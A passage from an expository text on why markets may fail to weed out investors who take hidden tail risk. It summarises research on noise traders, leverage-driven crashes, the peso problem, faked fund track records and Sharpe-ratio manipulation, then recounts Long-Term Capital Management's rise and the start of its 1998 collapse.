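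|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | +1.1% | −20% | 1,800 | 44% |
| 2.5% | +2.6% | −50% | 220 | 26% |
| 1% | +4.2% | −80% | 53 | 12% |
| 0.1% | +5.2% | −98% | 15 | 4% |

Selection removes investors with the worst errors within a crash or two but has little effect on those with small errors. Someone who underestimates the crash rate by a fifth may stay rich for many generations. In this economy, more extreme beliefs also bring bigger gains in calm years, so the investors who are most wrong do best until the first crash.

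### Overconfident traders who come out ahead

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) makes the best-known case against the market selection hypothesis. Noise traders trade on mistaken beliefs. In the model, they misjudge how variable returns are, take too much risk and spend more than rational investors do. They can still earn higher average returns, and with a probability close to one they eventually hold a large share of total wealth.

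A cautious investor's wealth can grow faster if the investor slightly underestimates the risk of a crash. In the running example, the Kelly rule puts 3.5 percent of wealth into tail selling, the share that maximizes long-run growth. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 should put in about half that, 1.8 percent. If this investor wrongly thinks that crashes come in 4.87 percent of years instead of 5, the share rises to 3.5 percent, because the mistake offsets the investor's caution. When the risk is this lopsided, the mistake helps only if it is small. At a believed rate of 4 percent, the same investor would put in about 16 percent and grow more slowly than someone who avoided tail selling altogether.

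Blume and Easley object that this model takes prices as given, so the two groups never really trade with each other. If overconfident traders came to own most of the market, their mistakes would affect prices, and rational traders could perhaps profit by betting against them. This is a good objection for a large stock market, but a weaker one for the case De Long and colleagues describe, where a small group of investors hardly affects prices.

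De Long and colleagues also argued that noise traders can thrive as a group even though each is likely to do badly, because a lucky few grow very rich and raise the ensemble average. Blume and Easley reply that this argument requires an infinite number of traders. In any finite group, even the luckiest member's luck eventually runs out, and the group's share of wealth goes to zero. They are right about the long-run limit, but the thousand independent tail sellers in the last section were still slightly ahead as a group after ten years.

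Mistaken traders can still influence prices after losing their wealth. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, model a stock that pays a single dividend at a distant date. In one example, some traders are far too pessimistic about the stock, and a quarter of the way to that date they have almost certainly lost nearly all their wealth. Yet in a wide range of circumstances, the stock is still about five times as volatile as it would be without them. The pessimists bet on extremely unlikely outcomes, and the prices of claims on those outcomes strongly affect the stock's price.

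### Firms that maximize profit and fail

Friedman's claim about firms has a different problem when profits are uncertain. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) proved that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its payments to owners is certain to go bankrupt eventually.

Each extra dollar a firm keeps helps it invest and cushions it against losses, but the benefit shrinks as the firm keeps more. Above a certain level, the owners gain more by taking the next dollar out. A profit-maximizing firm therefore pays out everything above that level, so its cushion stops growing and a run of losses will eventually exceed it.

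A simple game has the same feature. Suppose a firm starts with $5 million, gains $1 million in 60 percent of years, loses $1 million in the rest, and fails when its capital reaches zero. If it pays out everything above $5 million, it will fail after an average of 74 years. If it keeps all its earnings, it has only a 13 percent chance of ever failing. Keeping everything would leave the owners with nothing, but Dutta and Radner show that a firm that steadily pays out less than its average earnings can also have a chance of surviving forever.

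Firms that do not maximize profit can also find investors if they are profitable enough to offer the market rate of return. After a long time, practically all surviving firms will not have maximized profit, even if new firms of every kind keep arriving.

In this model, selection favors cautious firms, but only through bankruptcy. A firm with thin reserves pays its owners more in expectation, so they might choose it even knowing that it will fail. The model also leaves out new capital, which would keep many such firms in business.

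### How leverage grows until it causes a crash

In all the examples so far, the odds of a crash stay the same whatever investors do. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) describes a simulated market in which the growth of the risky funds causes the crash.

The risky funds in this market use leverage, which means they borrow to hold more assets than their own capital could buy. The market has one asset, and everyone knows its fair value is 1. Some traders buy and sell almost at random, so the price wanders above and below fair value. Ten funds buy the asset when it is underpriced and hold none when it is overpriced. They start with the same wealth and differ only in how aggressively they invest. When the price is 10 percent below fair value, the least aggressive fund invests half its wealth, while the most aggressive invests five times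 its wealth.

At first, prices usually recover, and a fund with five times the exposure makes five times the profit. Outside investors add money to funds whose recent returns beat a benchmark and withdraw it from those that fall short. Aggressive funds therefore receive a disproportionate share of both the profits and the new money, and the average leverage in the market rises. The funds also stabilize prices at this stage, because they buy whenever the price drops.

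Their lenders limit leverage, which eventually turns these buyers into sellers. Suppose a fund has $1 million of its own and $9 million of borrowed money, and its lender lets it hold at most ten times its own capital. If the price falls by 5 percent, the fund's holdings are worth $9.5 million and it still owes $9 million, so its own capital is down to $500,000. It can now hold only $5 million of the asset. The lender makes a margin call, a demand to repay part of the loan, and the fund must sell $4.5 million of the asset while the price is low.

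When the aggressive funds own much of the market, their sales push the price down further, which triggers margin calls at other funds, whose sales push it down again. In one long simulation, crashes twice wiped out all but the two least aggressive funds, and one of these two then dominated the market for long periods. Failed funds returned after 100 time steps with their original wealth and the same aggression, and leverage began to build up again.

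The random traders' demand changed by ordinary amounts just before the crashes, and some larger changes had caused no trouble earlier. Calm results from the years when the funds were small are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous they are once large. The strategy's success also turns what could have been separate failures into a shared one, because all the funds hold the same asset and sell it at the same time.

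Thurner and colleagues tested whether a fund gains by using more leverage than its rivals. They capped nine funds at a leverage of 3 and varied the cap of the tenth from 1 to 10. When its cap was above 3, the tenth fund earned its investors higher returns than the others and so attracted more capital. These results are averages over 50 simulations of 100,000 steps each, so they do not depend on one lucky calm period. Other managers would feel pressure to raise their own leverage, even if they knew the market would be safer if nobody did.

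Careful lenders can make matters worse. In another version of the model, banks lower the leverage limit when prices have been volatile and raise it when prices have been calm. This is sensible for a bank lending to a single fund, but when all the banks do it, more funds default for basic limits between about 7 and 15, because the lower limits force all the funds to sell at the same time.

The cycle depends partly on the model's assumption that equally aggressive funds replace those that fail. Without them, the first big crashes would end the cycle, and the cautious funds would win, as Friedman expected. Real markets have a supply of new managers and willing investors, but both may learn from the last crash. The spiral would also stop if lenders kept failing funds' assets instead of selling them. Thurner and colleagues note that this happened when Bear Stearns's hedge funds failed, after the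 bank found too few buyers.

### When more selection leaves less skill

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show in *When More Selection Is Worse* that trusting survivors more the longer they have survived can be a mistake, even when everyone takes the same amount of risk.

The simulation starts with 50 firms, about half of them skilled. A firm's performance is its skill, which is 1 or 0, plus a random amount of luck that it keeps for life, as it might with a good location or an early lead. In each period, new firms, half of them skilled on average, replace the worst-performing tenth.

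If luck follows a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms among survivors rises steadily. If luck has a long tail, so that a few firms are enormously lucky, the share rises at first and then falls back toward one half, and firms that have survived 100 rounds are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

This happens because each round raises the standard for survival. With the long-tailed luck used in the simulation, about 67 percent of firms that perform above 1 are skilled. Only 53 percent of those above 10 are skilled, because reaching that level takes extraordinary luck and one extra point of skill hardly helps. When luck is normally distributed instead, 98 percent of firms that perform above 4 are skilled.

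The decline disappears if firms draw new luck every period, since each period is then a new test of skill. It also disappears if firms only need to meet a fixed standard instead of beating others. It still occurs when no firm leaves and firms grow or shrink according to their relative performance, which is closer to how investors treat funds. Average performance keeps rising throughout, so the decline matters mainly to people who want to learn from the survivors or who expect the luck to end.

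In the running example, replacing the worst tenth of investors each year favors tail sellers more directly. Among a thousand tail sellers and a thousand cautious investors, about 50 tail sellers crash in a typical year if crashes are independent. The other 150 places in the bottom tenth go to cautious investors, who earned 4 percent while the remaining tail sellers earned 8. If newcomers are split evenly between the two kinds, tail sellers make up 70 percent of the population after ten years and about 95 percent after 45, and their share stays there, so this kind of selection does not weed them out even in the long run.

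### Winning in the limit and leading today

The theorems showing that accurate traders prevail in the long run assume a fixed group of people who live forever on their own wealth. They describe who holds the money after an unlimited time, but the damage from a crash depends on who holds the money when the crash happens.

In the two-claim economy, the price of a claim that pays a dollar in a crash is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. When the accurate trader and the optimist start with equal wealth, the claim costs 3 cents, although it is worth 5. After ten calm years, the optimist has 60 percent of the wealth and the claim costs 2.6 cents. If outside investors have also added 10 percent a year to the optimist's money, the optimist has 80 percent and the claim costs 1.8 cents, so protection against a crash is cheapest when the fewest people think they need it.

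## Why a track record cannot separate skill from hidden risk

Investors who want to keep their money away from the optimists described in the last section must first identify them, and usually the only evidence is a record of past returns. Until the first crash, a tail seller's record looks like a talented manager's. Economists had the same problem in the 1970s when they tried to judge traders' prices for the Mexican peso.

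### The peso problem

Mexico held its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar, or 8 cents per peso, from 1954 until August 1976. Toward the end of this period, traders were selling pesos for future delivery at less than 8 cents. These prices looked too low time after time, because the peso was still worth 8 cents when the delivery date came. Then Mexico let the peso float, and it lost more than a third of its value.

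Suppose the traders saw a 10 percent chance that the peso would fall to 5 cents within a year. A fair price for delivery in a year was then

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7 cents.

A buyer at this price gains 0.3 cents in a year without a devaluation and loses 2.7 cents in a year with one. Nine gains offset one loss, so the price is right on average. But a researcher whose data stop before the devaluation would conclude that the traders were making a mistake and the buyers were profiting without risk.

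The peso problem is the error of judging average returns from a sample in which a rare, foreseeable loss has not occurred or is under-represented. *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies* (Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall, 2001) defines it more generally as arising whenever events occur in the sample much more or less often than their true probabilities would suggest, which distorts the researcher's conclusions. The error can arise even if investors judged the odds perfectly, because it comes from the sample.

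Lewis (1991), in *Was There a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, credits the economist Kenneth Rogoff with first pointing out the effect, and applies it to American interest rates. Between October 1979 and 1982, the Federal Reserve let rates swing widely, and three-month deposits earned less than one-month deposits that were repeatedly renewed. Lewis argues that depositors accepted less on longer deposits because they expected the Federal Reserve to return to its old policy and rates to fall. They looked wrong for about three years, until the policy changed in late 1982.

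This kind of explanation is easy to abuse, because anyone can defend a bad forecast by pointing to an event that hasn't happened yet. Bekaert and colleagues looked for such events in other countries. Short-term rates in their American data never rose above 16.3 percent, but rates in Italy, Japan and Australia had all exceeded 19 percent. A model estimated from the combined data of seven countries explained some, but not all, of the apparent errors in American long-term rates.

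In these examples the rare event was missing from the data by chance. A fund manager can arrange for it to be missing by choosing a bet whose loss will probably come after investors have decided.

### A fund built on options

Foster and Young illustrate this with a fictional manager named Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds by at least 10 percent a year. Each January, Oz sells options on an event with a 10 percent chance of happening that year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each option pays its buyer $1 million if the event happens, so its fair price is $100,000.

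Oz keeps enough money in the fund to pay every buyer. If Oz sells *c* options, the fund has 100 + 0.1*c* million dollars and may owe *c* million. The two are equal when *c* = 111. Oz puts the $111 million in Treasury bills that yield 4 percent. Nine times out of ten the options expire worthless, and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million, a gross return of 15.5 percent. One time in ten Oz pays the buyers $111 million, and the investors are left with about $4.5 million in interest.

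The average of the two outcomes is about $104 million, which is what the investors would have had from Treasury bills alone. Oz charges the usual 2 percent of assets plus 20 percent of the return above the benchmark. In a good year these fees come to 4.3 percent, so the investors still see a net return of 11.2 percent. Over five years Oz can expect to collect more than $19 million in fees. The chance of getting through all five years without a loss is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. If the fund crashes, Oz can start another under a new name.

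### Copying any record

The trick works for any series of returns above a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is a safe asset, such as Treasury bills, and a skilled manager beats it by a factor *x* in a given year, where *x* = 1.03 means 3 percent better. An unskilled manager with *W* dollars can copy this result as follows.

1. Choose an event with probability 1 − 1/*x*. For *x* = 1.03 this is 2.9 percent.
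2. Sell *xW* options on the event. Each pays a dollar plus a year's interest if the event happens, so its fair price today is 1 − 1/*x* dollars.
3. The sale brings in *xW* × (1 − 1/*x*) = (*x* − 1)*W* dollars. Together with the original *W*, this makes *xW*, enough to back every option. Put it all in the safe asset.
4. With probability 1/*x* the event does not happen. The manager owes nothing and has *xW* dollars plus interest, exactly like the skilled manager.
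5. If the event does happen, the option buyers take everything.

The manager repeats this each year with that year's target. The chance of surviving every year is the product of the yearly chances, so an unskilled manager can copy the series *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ with probability

1 / (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₜ).

For 3 percent a year over ten years, this is 1/1.03^10, or 74 percent. The imitator needs no idea how the skilled manager earns the returns. Foster and Young give the chance of avoiding exposure for a range of records:

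| Return above the benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% a year | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% a year | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% a year | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% a year | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reporting makes no difference. A manager who must publish daily results can sell one-day options and still have a 74 percent chance of keeping up 3 percent a year for ten years, even though the record would have thousands of entries.

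The bottom right of the table offers investors some reassurance, because no unskilled strategy can beat these odds. Without skill, a fund's average final value is no higher than the benchmark's, and its value cannot fall below zero. Its chance of reaching *M* times the benchmark is therefore at most 1/*M*, since a higher chance would push its average above the benchmark's. A record of 20 percent a year above the benchmark for twenty years is strong evidence of something other than luck or options, at least if the manager reported it honestly, but 3 percent a year for ten years is weak evidence.

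How weak depends on how many managers use the trick. Suppose one manager in ten is skilled and beats the benchmark by 3 percent every year without fail. If all the others imitate this record, a manager who still has it after ten years is skilled with a probability of

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.744) = 13 percent,

barely more than before anyone looked at the record. If only one unskilled manager in twenty is an imitator and the rest have visibly mediocre results, the figure is 75 percent. Foster and Young proved that imitation is possible, not that it is common. They think managers very probably use more complex versions of Oz's scheme, but they don't estimate how many.

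Investors can still learn something from which funds fail. *Gambling for Dollars* (Bernhardt and Nosal, 2013) models investors who keep a fund going only if its latest return clears a cutoff. Weaker managers respond by maximizing their chance of just clearing it, even though they face a disastrous loss if they miss. A manager whose investments return $1.00 per dollar on average, and who can lose everything, can clear a cutoff of $1.05 with a probability of 1.00/1.05, or 95 percent. For a manager who averages $0.90, the probability is 86 percent. The weakest managers therefore tend to drop out first, and the remaining funds are better on average. This is the opposite of Denrell and colleagues' result, because these managers have to gamble again each time instead of keeping the same luck for life.

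### Deferred pay, personal stakes and penalties

Investors who can't recognize imitators also can't rely on deferred pay to keep them away, though many reformers favor it. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund receives nothing for ten years and then takes 20 percent of the amount by which the fund's final value exceeds the benchmark's. If the benchmark doubles over that period, Foster and Young calculate that an imitator who targets 3 percent a year above it has a 74 percent chance of receiving $13.8 million and a 26 percent chance of receiving nothing. Deferral denies pay to imitators who crash within the ten years, but most don't, and setting up the fund costs them almost nothing.

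Investors could also require managers to keep some of their own money in the fund. Managers can offset this stake by taking opposite positions elsewhere, but even if they couldn't, the rule would not deter someone who cares only about the average outcome. The options sell at a fair price, so the stake earns the benchmark return on average, which is as much as an unskilled manager could expect elsewhere, and the manager also collects fees. This argument seems weaker if the stake is most of what the manager owns, since few people would risk ruin for a fee. Foster and Young reply that risk aversion may change how high a return imitators aim for, but that most would still fake some returns.

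Penalties look more promising, and Foster and Young consider them the best approach in theory. A penalty is enforceable only if the manager leaves a deposit with a third party. Suppose the safe return is zero, the record to be copied is again 3 percent a year for ten years, and the fee for delivering it is 10 cents per dollar in the fund. A manager who fails to deliver it loses a deposit of *d* cents per dollar in the fund.

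A skilled manager could have invested the deposit privately and earned 34.4 percent on it over the ten years, so the job is worth taking only if 10 is more than 0.344*d*, which means a deposit below 29 cents. An imitator has a 74.4 percent chance of earning the fee and a 25.6 percent chance of losing the deposit, so the job is worth taking if 0.744 × 10 is more than 0.256*d*, which also means a deposit below 29 cents. The two limits are the same for every fee and every record, so any penalty harsh enough to deter imitators also deters skilled managers. This is because multiplying the imitator's condition by the final value of a dollar, here 1.344, gives the skilled manager's condition.

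The proof assumes that imitators are indifferent to risk. A smaller deposit would deter an imitator who dislikes risk, so a carefully chosen penalty could keep some imitators out. But real skilled managers have bad years, and the risk of being penalized by mistake would deter some of them too.

Foster and Young (2010) concluded in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers from returns alone. Managers can still game schemes that postpone bonuses or let investors take back pay (clawbacks), unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies.

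In *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, Makarov and Plantin (2015) are more hopeful about contracts. In their model, investors judge a manager's skill from returns and move their money accordingly, and the manager can secretly make trades that earn nothing extra on average. In a simplified version, managers who can choose any pattern of gains and losses sell disaster insurance, and add random noise to the premium so that investors can't recognize it. The temptation to gamble is greatest for impatient managers and for those whose skill would earn a lot in a larger fund. "Fallen stars", who started well and then disappointed, are particularly likely to gamble.

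Many hedge funds pay their managers a performance fee only on gains above the fund's previous peak, known as the high-water mark. Makarov and Plantin found that this fee removes the temptation to gamble if investors don't add or withdraw money in response to the fund's results, but generally not if they do. The contract they propose defers pay to a date that changes with the manager's cumulative performance, and adjusts the promised amount so that the manager never gains by leaving. It relies on gambling misleading investors only temporarily, because true skill shows in the long run.

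This result is compatible with Foster and Young's, because a contract can remove a manager's reason to gamble without helping investors judge whether the manager is any good. But investors may wait a very long time for a faker to fail, since someone who fakes returns of 3 percent a year has a 55 percent chance of lasting two decades.

### Inflating the Sharpe ratio

Professional investors usually adjust returns for risk before they compare managers. Their most common yardstick is the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe developed in 1966 for judging mutual funds:

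Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe asset) / standard deviation of returns.

The standard deviation measures only the ups and downs that have already happened. In the running example, if the safe return is the cautious strategy's 4 percent and the tail seller's good years average 8 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, the tail seller's Sharpe ratio before the first crash is about 2, which is excellent. The ratio is less than 0.01 when crashes are included at their true frequency.

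Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, used real market prices to calculate how a hypothetical fund with such a strategy would have performed from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund, called Capital Decimation Partners, started with $10 million and regularly sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The options expired within three months and paid out only if the index had fallen by more than about 7 percent at expiry.

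| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio (annual) | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $1 | $27.20 | $3.67 |

The fund even survived the crisis that followed Russia's default in August 1998. It lost 18 percent that month and 16 percent the next, but finished the year up 87 percent. But the eight years contained nothing like October 1987, when the index fell by about 20 percent in one day. Lo's record of the fund's trades shows that it opened with 2,300 contracts that required it to pay if the index, then at 387, fell below 360. After a 20 percent fall, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million, more than its capital and the premiums combined.

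Managers can raise their Sharpe ratios further by giving up their largest gains, because unusually large gains increase the standard deviation, which is the ratio's measure of risk. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes a hypothetical analyst who always knew which half of the companies in each industry would do better over the coming year. From 1981 to 1999, this analyst would never have lost money, but would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26 because the gains varied from year to year.

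They then worked out that the best way to inflate the ratio without skill is to sell options against both large rises and large falls in the market, which produces modest regular profits and an occasional crash. In one of their examples, this raises the ratio of a stock index from 0.631 to 0.748, and selling just one kind of option achieves most of the increase. The increase is moderate because both ratios include crashes at their true frequency. It could be far larger in a short record without a crash.

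Goetzmann and colleagues give the example of Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. It appears to have achieved this ratio partly by selling put options. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account they cite, the fund's manager had told the museum that the fund could lose money only if the stocks behind its options dropped by more than 30 percent.

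Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, a paper they wrote with Goetzmann and Matthew Spiegel, propose a score that managers cannot improve in this way. It resembles the average utility that an investor would have had from the fund's returns:

score = ln(average of [(1 + fund return) / (1 + safe return)]^(1 − *ρ*)) / (1 − *ρ*),

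where *ρ* is the investor's risk aversion. With *ρ* = 3, large losses weigh very heavily. If the tail seller in the running example has one crash in twenty years, the Sharpe ratio is still slightly above zero, but the new score ranks the fund with one that loses about 15 percent every year. Before the crash, however, the score puts the tail seller ahead of the cautious strategy for every value of *ρ*. Such a score can stop managers from raising their expected result through options, but it can't count a loss that hasn't happened.

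Analysts can also treat a record as suspicious because it is too good. Rácz's *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* describes the "doubt ratio", which uses the same score to calculate how risk-averse an investor would have to be to turn the fund down. An implausibly high value is a warning sign, although a highly skilled manager could produce one too.

Investors cannot realistically wait for enough data to measure the risk directly. Lo calculated that if a crash has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, an investor would need 475 years of results to estimate that chance to within about 2 percentage points.

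### What investors can learn from a fund's holdings

The transparency that Foster and Young propose would have exposed both Oz and Capital Decimation Partners immediately, since anyone who saw the list of options would know where the profits came from. It would also help with new funds, because, as Jorion (2018) notes in *Risk Management for Alternative Investments*, risk measures based on returns are useless for managers with short track records, who run a large share of the industry.

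But a list of holdings may not reveal the risk. Lo invented another fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, that trades 500 stocks and publishes its positions. In one stock, it begins with 7,057 shares at $40, holds 33,013 when the price drops to $36.50, and cuts back to 5,843 when the price recovers to just under $40. The trades follow a formula that reproduces the gains and losses of someone who has sold a put option on the stock, using only shares and borrowed money. To an investor who sees only the positions, they look like ordinary bargain hunting.

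To detect this, investors would need to know the trading rule, but managers keep their rules secret because rivals could copy them. Lo called for new measures that would reveal a fund's risks without giving away its strategy. Foster and Young warn that such measures are extremely hard to design, because managers can use derivatives to get around them.

### What hedge fund returns show

Most hedge funds keep their positions secret, so researchers have looked for signs of option selling in their returns. Using data from the late 1990s, Lo compared hedge fund indexes with the S&P 500, separately for months when the market rose and months when it fell. Funds that bought stocks in developing countries gained about 0.16 percent for each 1 percent rise in the S&P 500, but lost about 1.49 percent for each 1 percent fall. Anyone who saw only the rising months would have thought these funds had little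 exposure to the American market. Funds that traded options against each other tended to lose in both directions, by 0.78 percent for each 1 percent rise and 0.33 percent for each 1 percent fall. These estimates come from about four years of data with one major crisis.

Other researchers found similar patterns. Foster and Young cite a 2004 study by Vikas Agarwal and Narayan Naik, who found that the returns of many stock-oriented hedge funds resembled those from selling put options on the S&P 500. Goetzmann and colleagues cite similar findings for merger arbitrage, in which funds buy shares in companies that have agreed to a takeover. These funds usually make a small profit when the deal goes through and take a large loss when it collapses. Makarov and Plantin cite a 2012 study by Hao Jiang and Bryan Kelly, who found that a significant number of hedge funds were exposed to tail risk.

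The exposure is therefore fairly widespread, but it doesn't show how many managers are imitators. As Foster and Young say of Agarwal and Naik's result, the managers may not have consciously chosen such a strategy. Some may have told their investors about the risk, and some may have earned a fair premium for bearing it.

Bernhardt and Nosal describe research showing that hedge funds report small gains far more often than small losses. The researchers suspected that about a tenth of funds were misreporting. Bernhardt and Nosal think much of the pattern could instead come from legal strategies that aim just above the return investors demand. Such strategies would also explain why very large losses are more common than moderately large ones. Many of the worst results are missing because funds that close often disappear from the databases. By one estimate Bernhardt and Nosal cite, leaving out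 these funds raises measured hedge fund returns by 4 percent.

Past returns are also weak evidence of whether funds will crash together. Lo modeled funds that are unrelated in normal times but share a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any period. If the catastrophe's effect has ten times the variance of the funds' ordinary ups and downs, the correlation between two funds is less than 1 percent over all periods but about 91 percent in a catastrophe. An investor who spreads money across many such funds because their records look independent is still exposed to the shared catastrophe.

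## Long-Term Capital Management and other funds that failed after years of gains

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund whose investments, like the funds in Lo's model, seemed unrelated until they all lost money together. It lost almost 90 percent of its capital between January and September 1998, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's investigative agency.

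John Meriwether, a former vice chairman of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, launched Long-Term Capital Management in February 1994. His partners included David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, economists who later won the Nobel Prize. Merton had earlier joined Samuelson in criticizing the Kelly rule. *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, by Fleming and Liu, reports that investors earned 20 percent after fees in 1994, 43 percent in 1995, 41 percent in 1996 and 17 percent in 1997. A dollar invested at the start had grown to about $2.83 by the end of 1997.

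### How a convergence trade works

LTCM looked for pairs of assets that should have had nearly the same value but sold at different prices. It bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one short, meaning it borrowed the asset, sold it and planned to buy it back later. A general rise or fall in the market then moved both prices about equally, and LTCM profited if the two prices converged.

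MacKenzie's chapter *Arbitrage*, based partly on interviews with LTCM's partners and their rivals, uses Royal Dutch and Shell as an example of the fund's trades. The two companies split the income of a single oil group in a fixed ratio, but in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 percent more than the split justified. LTCM bought Shell shares, sold Royal Dutch short and waited for the difference to shrink.

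Most price differences were much smaller, so LTCM borrowed money to make them worth pursuing. In another of MacKenzie's examples, the profit came from a gap between the yield on government bonds and the fixed interest rate on swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. The position was $5 billion, but LTCM committed only $100 million to $125 million of its own capital. About $50 million of this covered the part of the price that lenders would not finance, and the rest was a reserve against temporary losses. The trade earned $35 million in eight months or less, which was 0.7 percent of the position but 28 to 35 percent of the capital.

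A 1 percent loss on the position would have been $50 million, enough to use up most or all of the reserve. LTCM could still expect a profit if it held the trade until the bonds matured, but the rare large loss would come if it had to sell before then.

LTCM also took on tail risk directly by selling five-year stock index options in 1997. The prices implied yearly volatility of 20 percent or more for the S&P 500, though the index's actual volatility had been between 10 and 13 percent for several years. LTCM hedged against moves in the indexes, but it would still lose money if investors became more fearful and the options rose in price.

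### Returning capital and raising leverage

At the end of 1997, LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors but apparently kept its positions the same size, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. The group consisted of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators. LTCM held about $125 billion in assets in both August 1997 and August 1998. If its assets stayed at that level throughout, its leverage changed as follows.

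| Date | Capital | Assets per dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1997, before returning money | $7.5 billion | 17 |
| January 1, 1998 | $4.8 billion | 26 |
| July 31, 1998 | $4.1 billion | 30 |
| August 31, 1998 | $2.3 billion | 54 |

LTCM's leverage doubled between January and the end of August without any new borrowing, because losses reduced its capital. The same effect triggers margin calls in Thurner and colleagues' simulated market.

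LTCM's leverage at the start of 1998 was not unusual for Wall Street. GAO lists leverage ratios of 34 for Goldman Sachs, 30 for Merrill Lynch and 22 for Morgan Stanley. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considered the investment banks' assets less volatile, and the banks had other sources of income. MacKenzie argues that blaming leverage for the failure is like blaming a plane crash on the fact that the plane had left the ground. This is fair for the strategy in general, which needs leverage to be profitable, but LTCM chose to increase its leverage by returning $2.7 billion to investors. By late September it had lost about $4.4 billion. If it had kept the $2.7 billion, the same losses would have left it with $3.1 billion.

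### Who could see the risk

LTCM gave its investors and lenders balance sheets and income statements, which showed how much it had borrowed but little about what it was betting on. The President's Working Group concluded that these investors and lenders almost certainly did not understand the risks. Lenders accepted so little information partly because the partners were famous, which regulators called a "halo" effect, and partly because they were competing for LTCM's profitable business. They generally took collateral for what LTCM owed them on a given day, but often none for what it might owe after a shock. Some firms refused to deal with LTCM because they expected it to give them too little information.

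In March 1998, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission received a report showing LTCM's leverage and large derivatives positions, and found no reason to ask questions. Bank examiners looked at one bank at a time, and LTCM was never among any bank's largest exposures after accounting for collateral.

The partners underestimated the risk too. Five years of data showed correlations of 0.1 or less between their trades, and they assumed 0.3 to be safe. Their model predicted annual volatility of 14.5 percent in the fund's value. The actual figure was 11 percent, below the 20 percent they had told investors to expect.

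During the crisis, the correlations between LTCM's trades rose to about 0.7. The fund had thirteen major positions that August, and for thirteen equally risky trades, a rise in correlation from 0.1 to 0.7 doubles the portfolio's volatility. A volatility of 11 percent a year is about 3 percent a month. Doubling that for the correlations, and nearly doubling it again for the higher leverage, gives roughly 12 percent a month. The fund lost 44 percent in August, so the individual trades must also have moved much more than they had in the past.

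*Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management* (Jorion, 2000) blames the fund's failure on its reliance on short-term history and its concentration of risk. On this account, LTCM's risk model had a peso problem. MacKenzie defends the partners against the charge of recklessness. They tested the portfolio against events such as a stock market crash, and bought what amounted to insurance against a default by Italy. They also lost heavily when the fund failed, which suggests they believed it was safe. Jorion's criticism still stands, because a safety margin added to figures from a calm period may be far too small for a crisis. The President's Working Group adds that the partners had an incentive to raise leverage, since it increased returns and fees on each dollar of capital. They could have responded to this incentive while sincerely believing the fund was safe.

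### How imitators found the trades

LTCM's results attracted more money than the fund wanted, and it soon closed to most new investors. In January 1998, a new imitator called Convergence Asset Management raised $700 million in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. According to Meriwether, traders at other firms heard that LTCM had made $2 billion in a year and were asked why they couldn't do the same.

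Traders had been copying Meriwether's group since its days at Salomon. The economist Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs from 1985 to 1987, told MacKenzie how this worked. When Meriwether's group bought a mortgage bond that looked barely attractive in a rival's model, the rival would infer that the bond looked much better in Salomon's model and adjust its own model to give a similar result. The adjusted model then seemed to confirm the trade, although it provided no independent evidence.

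Other traders found the same opportunities without copying LTCM. The Royal Dutch and Shell trade, for example, was already well known. At first, the extra buyers probably helped LTCM by making prices converge sooner. But LTCM partner Eric Rosenfeld confirmed to MacKenzie that they also made new trades harder to find. The fee for a guarantee falls in the same way when more people offer it. When LTCM returned capital to investors but kept its positions, it raised the potential return on each remaining dollar.

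### August and September 1998

The first large seller was Salomon, Meriwether's old employer. Its American arbitrage desk had lost about $200 million by June 1998, and on July 7 Salomon's new owner announced that the desk would close. The traders who sold off the desk's positions were not accountable for the resulting losses, so they sold quickly, which hurt everyone with similar trades.

On August 17, Russia devalued its currency and defaulted on ruble debt. LTCM owned little Russian debt, but investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily traded assets. LTCM had generally sold such assets short, so it lost money in many markets at once. On August 21 alone it lost $550 million.

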